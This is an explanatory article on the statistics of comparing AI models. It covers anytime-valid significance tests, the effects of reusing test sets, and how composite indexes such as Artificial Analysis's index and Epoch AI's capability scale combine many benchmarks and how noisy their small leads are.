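Their alternative remains valid however often anyone checks the results. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, on each question, bets a fixed fraction of their current money that model A will do better than model B. If the fraction is half, the money grows by 50% when only A is right, shrinks by 50% when only B is right and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units is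 therefore evidence at the 5% level, whenever it happens. The actual method averages the money of several gamblers who bet different fractions, so that it can detect both small and large differences.

This freedom reduces statistical power somewhat. In an earlier example, A won 14 of 18 disagreements, which gives an ordinary p-value of 3%. The gambler who bets half each time would end with 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁴, or about 18 units, just short of the threshold. The method also requires a list of models fixed in advance, so it corrects for repeated looks but not for new variants designed in response to the results.

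### Evidence that reuse does less harm than feared

In theory, someone who tries enough variants on the same test set and sees every score can end up with a model that fits only that set. The best-known evidence that overfitting is milder in practice comes from two 2019 studies, one by Recht and colleagues on the image collection ImageNet and one by Roelofs and colleagues on overfitting in machine learning more broadly. Sun and colleagues cite both, along with a 2026 paper by Bertran, Roth and Wu on AI research agents, to support the claim that reuse often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

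Their own experiment fits this pattern. Accepting the highest score in each of 200 rounds on the same 2,000 examples overstated the final gain by only 0.4 points out of about 7. One likely reason is that successive versions of a program make many of the same mistakes, so the choice of examples raises or lowers their scores by similar amounts.

The reassurance probably doesn't extend to small benchmarks. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, while many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks, and the self-improvement loops with 64 questions overstated their gains by 6 points. Agents also search faster than people, and a single run in the forest-cover experiment could test up to 1,600 candidates. Even the 0.4-point overstatement, which hardly matters for a 7-point gain, would be a large part of a reported 1-point gain.

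## Combining 148 benchmarks into one ability score

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, so a table of all published scores is mostly empty. Composite indexes reduce such a table to one score per model, and the leading models' scores often differ by only a point or two.

The simplest index is an average. It is fair only if every model is tested on the same benchmarks, because leaving out the hard ones raises a model's average. A model that scores 95% on MATH-500 and 45% on AIME averages 70%, so it would rank below a weaker model that was tested only on MATH-500 and scored 85%.

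### A weighted average of nine tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reduces this problem by running the tests itself. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Wang's rule of thumb roughly estimates the noise in this index. The table applies it to two models near 50% accuracy, where noise is greatest. The figures for repeated tests assume that data noise is half the size of prediction noise, the top of the range Wang found. Standard errors are in points.

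| Test | Weight | Tasks | Runs | Standard error of a difference | Times weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | 1 | – | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 3 | 4.1 | 0.61 |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
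| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.15 |

Squaring the entries in the last column, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the difference between two models' index scores. A lead would therefore need to be about 2 points to be significant. AA-Briefcase would add some more noise. Its score comes from chess-style ratings, and a 100-point rating lead adds 0.75 points to the index.

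FrontierCode, the two Terminal-Bench tests and CritPt have only 308 tasks in total, but they make up half of the index's weight and account for more than 90% of the noise in the table. This is a reasonable tradeoff for testing agents on long tasks, but it means the 4,000 questions in AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond do little to make the index precise.

Changing the tests in an index can change the gap between two models more than noise does. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on an outdated version of one independent index, but the two tied at 53 on the current version, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a comparison on the French website Le Recul.

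### A fitted ability scale

The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The framework comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

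expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and α together from the known scores. It can work out how much harder one benchmark is than another from the models that took both, so taking only hard benchmarks doesn't lower a model's capability estimate.

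WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale. The table shows their expected scores at four levels of capability. The first two rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two are calculated by applying the formula to Epoch AI's slopes.

| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
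| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

Near the middle of the curves, one ECI point corresponds to 2 points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If scores there scatter around the curve by 10 points, the central value in Epoch AI's starting assumption, one ARC-AGI score estimates a model's ECI with a standard error of about 2 points, and one WeirdML score with a standard error of 5. At an ECI of 166, the ARC-AGI curve is nearly flat, and the standard error from one score grows to about 8. A fitted scale therefore gives little weight to benchmarks that a model has almost mastered. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

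The scatter includes everything that moves a score off the curve. Some of it is sampling noise or differences in setup, but some comes from a model being better at one kind of task, and adding more questions would not average that out.

Epoch AI reports each ECI with a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability if the assumptions hold. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no interval, and the other models' intervals show their positions relative to these two. As with ordinary error bars, checking whether two models' intervals overlap does not test the difference between them.

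### A table that is 90% empty

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) uses 5,371 published scores, all from developers, for 354 model configurations (models with particular settings) on 148 benchmarks. Each configuration has about 15 scores on average, so the data cover only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark. The paper fits curves much like Epoch AI's to these scores and gives each model one ability score.

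To see whether using every benchmark helps, they compared the full collection with a suite of ten benchmarks from an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. They hid whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the same models using each set, and measured how well the rankings matched the hidden results. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for models with at least three scores on the ten-benchmark suite.

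| Method | Ten benchmarks | All benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardized scores | 0.819 | 0.827 | +0.008 |
| Fitted curves, equal weights | 0.804 | 0.840 | +0.037 |
| Fitted curves, similar benchmarks down-weighted | 0.804 | 0.839 | +0.035 |
| Fitted straight lines | 0.823 | 0.849 | +0.026 |

With down-weighting, the gain is real but small, at 0.035 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.052). If ability and scores are both normally distributed, this gain raises the share of model pairs ordered correctly on a hidden benchmark from 80% to about 82%. Straight lines did slightly better than the curves, so the curves aren't essential either.

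Removing scores that weren't comparable helped about as much as adding more scores. Developers often test with different settings, and 38 of the benchmarks had unresolved differences of this kind. On a fixed set of 66 hidden benchmarks, switching from the small suite to the full collection raised the correlation from 0.743 to 0.794. Removing any of those 38 from the small suite instead raised it to 0.791. When they were removed from both, the full collection's correlation was only 0.024 higher, a difference that is not significant after correction for 20 comparisons.

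A second test suggests that using more benchmarks helps when the test conditions match. Lin and Lin used results from 30 model configurations on BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks. The models were all tested under the same conditions, and almost no results were missing. Using the full collection instead of ten tasks raised the correlation from 0.166 to 0.249. Both correlations are low, which suggests that general ability poorly predicts performance on single tasks among these older models.

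### Down-weighting similar benchmarks

If an index gives every benchmark equal weight, five arithmetic tests count five times as much as one programming test. Lin and Lin reduce this imbalance with weights based on the benchmarks' written descriptions. A language model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two benchmarks then depends on the angle d between their vectors:

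similarity = e^(−d²/(2h²))

Here h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. Each benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the list, including itself. A benchmark unlike any other has a sum of 1 and keeps its full weight. Five identical entries each have a sum of 5, so each gets a weight of 1/5 and together they count as one benchmark. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 each get a weight of 1/1.5, or about 1.33 together.

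Lin and Lin tested the new weights by adding four exact copies of a benchmark to the table and refitting the scale. They repeated this for eight benchmarks. Out of 354 ranks, models moved by an average of 5.9 with standardized averages, 1.95 with fitted curves and equal weights, and 0.63 with the new weights. With the new weights, the average was 0.96 when the copies had reworded descriptions. The new weights don't fully protect against duplicates, since one model still moved 44 ranks when exact copies were added.

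The weights are useful because they prevent someone from changing the ranking by listing a favorite test many times. They did not measurably improve predictions. Compared with equal weights, they changed the correlation with hidden benchmarks by −0.002 among the models in the table above and by +0.002 in a larger group, and both intervals include zero.

### Correlated scores and independent noise

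Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) analyzed the scores of 5,452 language models on MMLU's 57 subjects and found that two dimensions explain 90% of the variation. For 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, eight dimensions were enough. Additional benchmarks can still provide useful evidence when their scores are correlated, because their errors may not be.

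Suppose that models' general ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each benchmark adds two independent errors, one with a standard deviation of 2 points because some models happen to suit that benchmark, and one of 3 points from question noise. The correlation between scores on any two benchmarks is then 10²/(10² + 2² + 3²), or 0.88. The earlier formula for the effective number of benchmarks needs the correlation between errors, which is zero here. Using 0.88 instead would make twelve benchmarks count as only 1.1. One benchmark measures general ability with a standard error of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, and the average of twelve has a standard error of 1.0.

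The high correlation makes the twelve benchmarks useful for estimating a shared ability, since each is a new measurement of nearly the same thing. In a simulation by Lin and Lin, new measurements reduced the error in estimated ability even when the total weight of each ability stayed fixed, while copies of old measurements did not.

If all twelve benchmarks test chemistry, they probably share the same quirk, because a model trained on a lot of chemistry will do better on all of them. The standard error for general ability is then √(2² + 3²/12), or 2.2 points. Adding more chemistry tests can't bring it below 2, though it would make the estimate of chemistry ability more precise. Twelve small gains on similar benchmarks can therefore be strong evidence of a gain in one field but little evidence of a gain in any other.

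Descriptions may be a poor guide to which benchmarks share such quirks. After removing the effect of general ability from the BIG-bench scores, Lin and Lin found no clear link between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how closely their remaining scores agreed. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions may therefore discount some useful evidence.

### Missing and self-reported scores

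The new weights can fail when scores are missing from the table. Suppose the table lists a benchmark five times, each with a weight of 1/5. The benchmark then counts fully for a model with all five scores, but only a fifth as much for a model that reported only the original. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had the copies, the new weights did worse than equal weights, moving models by 0.76 ranks instead of 0.68.

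Such gaps are common. For the typical benchmark and its nearest neighbor by description, only about 36% of the models with a score on one also have a score on the other. Lin and Lin later changed the method to calculate weights separately for each model, using the benchmarks with reported scores for that model. This cut the movement in the same test to 0.15 ranks.

Neither version can correct for scores that developers withheld because they were bad. A fitted scale allows for a model that skips hard benchmarks, but the fit assumes that the published scores are typical of the model. If scores scatter by 10 points around the curve, a developer who published only the best eight of 20, as in the earlier example, would report scores about 9 points too high on average. If those scores are near the middle of the curve, they would raise the model's ECI by almost 2 points on benchmarks as steep as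 ARC-AGI and by almost 5 on less steep ones like WeirdML.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. It adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whatever the outcome, and this should reduce the bias. It also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do so more aggressively.

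### What a tie or a small lead means

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Fable led 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's separate scale for software engineering, so a programmer choosing by ECI would have picked the model with the lower software score.

A model's index score can also change after the model is released. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, up from 164 but still behind GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so scores can shift slightly even for models with no new data.

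Even a real lead may be too small to matter. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the evaluator METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. At that rate, a 1-point lead would mean a time horizon about 15% longer.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were close on the ECI, both scored an average of 65% on the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

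The next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had similar ECI scores but less similar results on Epoch AI's tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in November Fable 5.2 reached a record ECI of 174 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

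A gap of 17 points between the two models may not be statistically significant, because the number of tasks is small. With 11 tasks, as in October, a paired t-test would find the gap significant only if its standard deviation across tasks were less than about 25 points. The standard deviation could easily be larger, since the tasks are as different as graphics and research writing.

Even if the gap is real, it is compatible with a tie on the index. Lin and Lin found a rank correlation of 0.84 for hidden benchmarks, which means that models of equal ability can still differ considerably on a new benchmark. If scores are normally distributed, the difference between two models of equal ability has a standard deviation of about three quarters of the spread among all models. For example, if models' scores on the new benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, two models with identical index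 scores would typically differ by about 15. For someone who needs a model for a particular job, a test on 11 of their own tasks may therefore be more informative than a small lead on an index of 41 benchmarks.
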